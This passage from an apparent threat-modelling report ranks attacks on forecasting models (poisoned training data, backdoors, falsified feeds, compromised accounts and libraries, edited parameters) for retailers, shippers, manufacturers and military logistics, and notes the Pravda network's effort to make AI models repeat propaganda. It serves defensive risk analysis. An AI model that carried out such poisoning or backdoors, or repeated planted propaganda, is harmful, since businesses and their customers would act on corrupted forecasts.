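Compromised accounts rank second for this retailer. Compromised libraries rise to third, because a malicious version installed automatically would run during the next day's training. Edited model parameters fall to last, because that training would overwrite them. Inflated partner forecasts hardly matter, because the retailer's customers are shoppers.

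For a shipper that buys vessel positions, falsified outside feeds matter most. Jamming already corrupts many ship positions, so the shipper can be harmed even if nobody is targeting it. With so many false tracks, one more falsified on purpose would also attract little attention. Attacks on the data supplier's accounts come next, because an attacker who got into them could bypass the supplier's filters. Fake page views drop almost to the bottom of the ranking, though fake adverts for loads could matter if the shipper also forecasts freight demand.

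A manufacturer that relies on its partners' forecasts can still rank inflated forecasts as the most important attack, by a wide margin. Signatures and passwords don't stop them, because the sender is genuine. If the manufacturer also trained a model jointly with a few of these partners, poisoned updates would move up to third. Staff could also sabotage the data, since a planner who types in a partner's forecasts may fear being replaced by the model as much as the data labellers in the 2022 survey did.

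A military logistics office that buys commercial data has a different kind of opponent, a hostile state that doesn't need to make money from a false forecast. For that state, delaying fuel or spare parts once, at the right moment, could justify years of work. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, announced a panel for February 2027 on whether commanders can trust AI built from commercial and open-source data. The announcement gives no example of an attack on military logistics, but it describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat propaganda, so people with political aims are already putting effort into this kind of manipulation.

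Falsified feeds still come first for the military office, because armed forces already jam satellite signals. Replaced files and compromised accounts come next. Backdoors rise from last place to fourth, since a backdoor can stay hidden in peacetime and a state can fund the preparation. Optimised poisoning also rises for the same reason. Apruzzese's argument about cost still applies, but the attacker has a much larger budget and more to gain.

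### Attacks that nobody noticed or reported

The table underrepresents attacks that are hard to detect, because people can only document attacks they notice. Suppose companies suffer ten attacks a year with fake orders and ten with backdoors. If they notice half of the fake-order attacks and report half of those, the public learns of two or three a year. If they notice only 2% of the backdoors and report half of those, the public learns of one every ten years. Fake orders would then look like a real threat and backdoors like a problem found only in research, even though both were equally common.

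In the HiddenLayer survey, 31% of organisations didn't know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year, and 53% said they had withheld a report of one because they feared the reaction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds a large academic literature on AI security but relatively few documented incidents. These findings could mean that attacks are rare, or that many go undetected or unreported.

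In the trade press, Logistics Viewpoints' *Secure by Design* warns that a subtle distortion in demand data can spread into replenishment decisions, and ITPro warns that poisoned supply-chain models could stop production lines, but neither cites a real case.

The top of the ranking is the most certain part, because inflated orders have already cost companies money. That would be true even if many backdoors had gone undetected. The order of rows 4 to 6 is much less certain, because it depends on what thieves do with access they have already shown they can get. One confirmed case of a thief rewriting a sales history to change orders would move compromised accounts above falsified feeds for most companies. Rows 7 to 9 are low partly because few companies train models jointly and partly because the attacks seem to cost more than they earn. The cost argument doesn't depend on incident reports,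 but it assumes the attacker wants money.

Parameter editing is the hardest attack to rank because it can go unnoticed. A company that has never stored a hash of its model files has no simple way to find out whether someone changed one last year, and retraining has probably removed the evidence.
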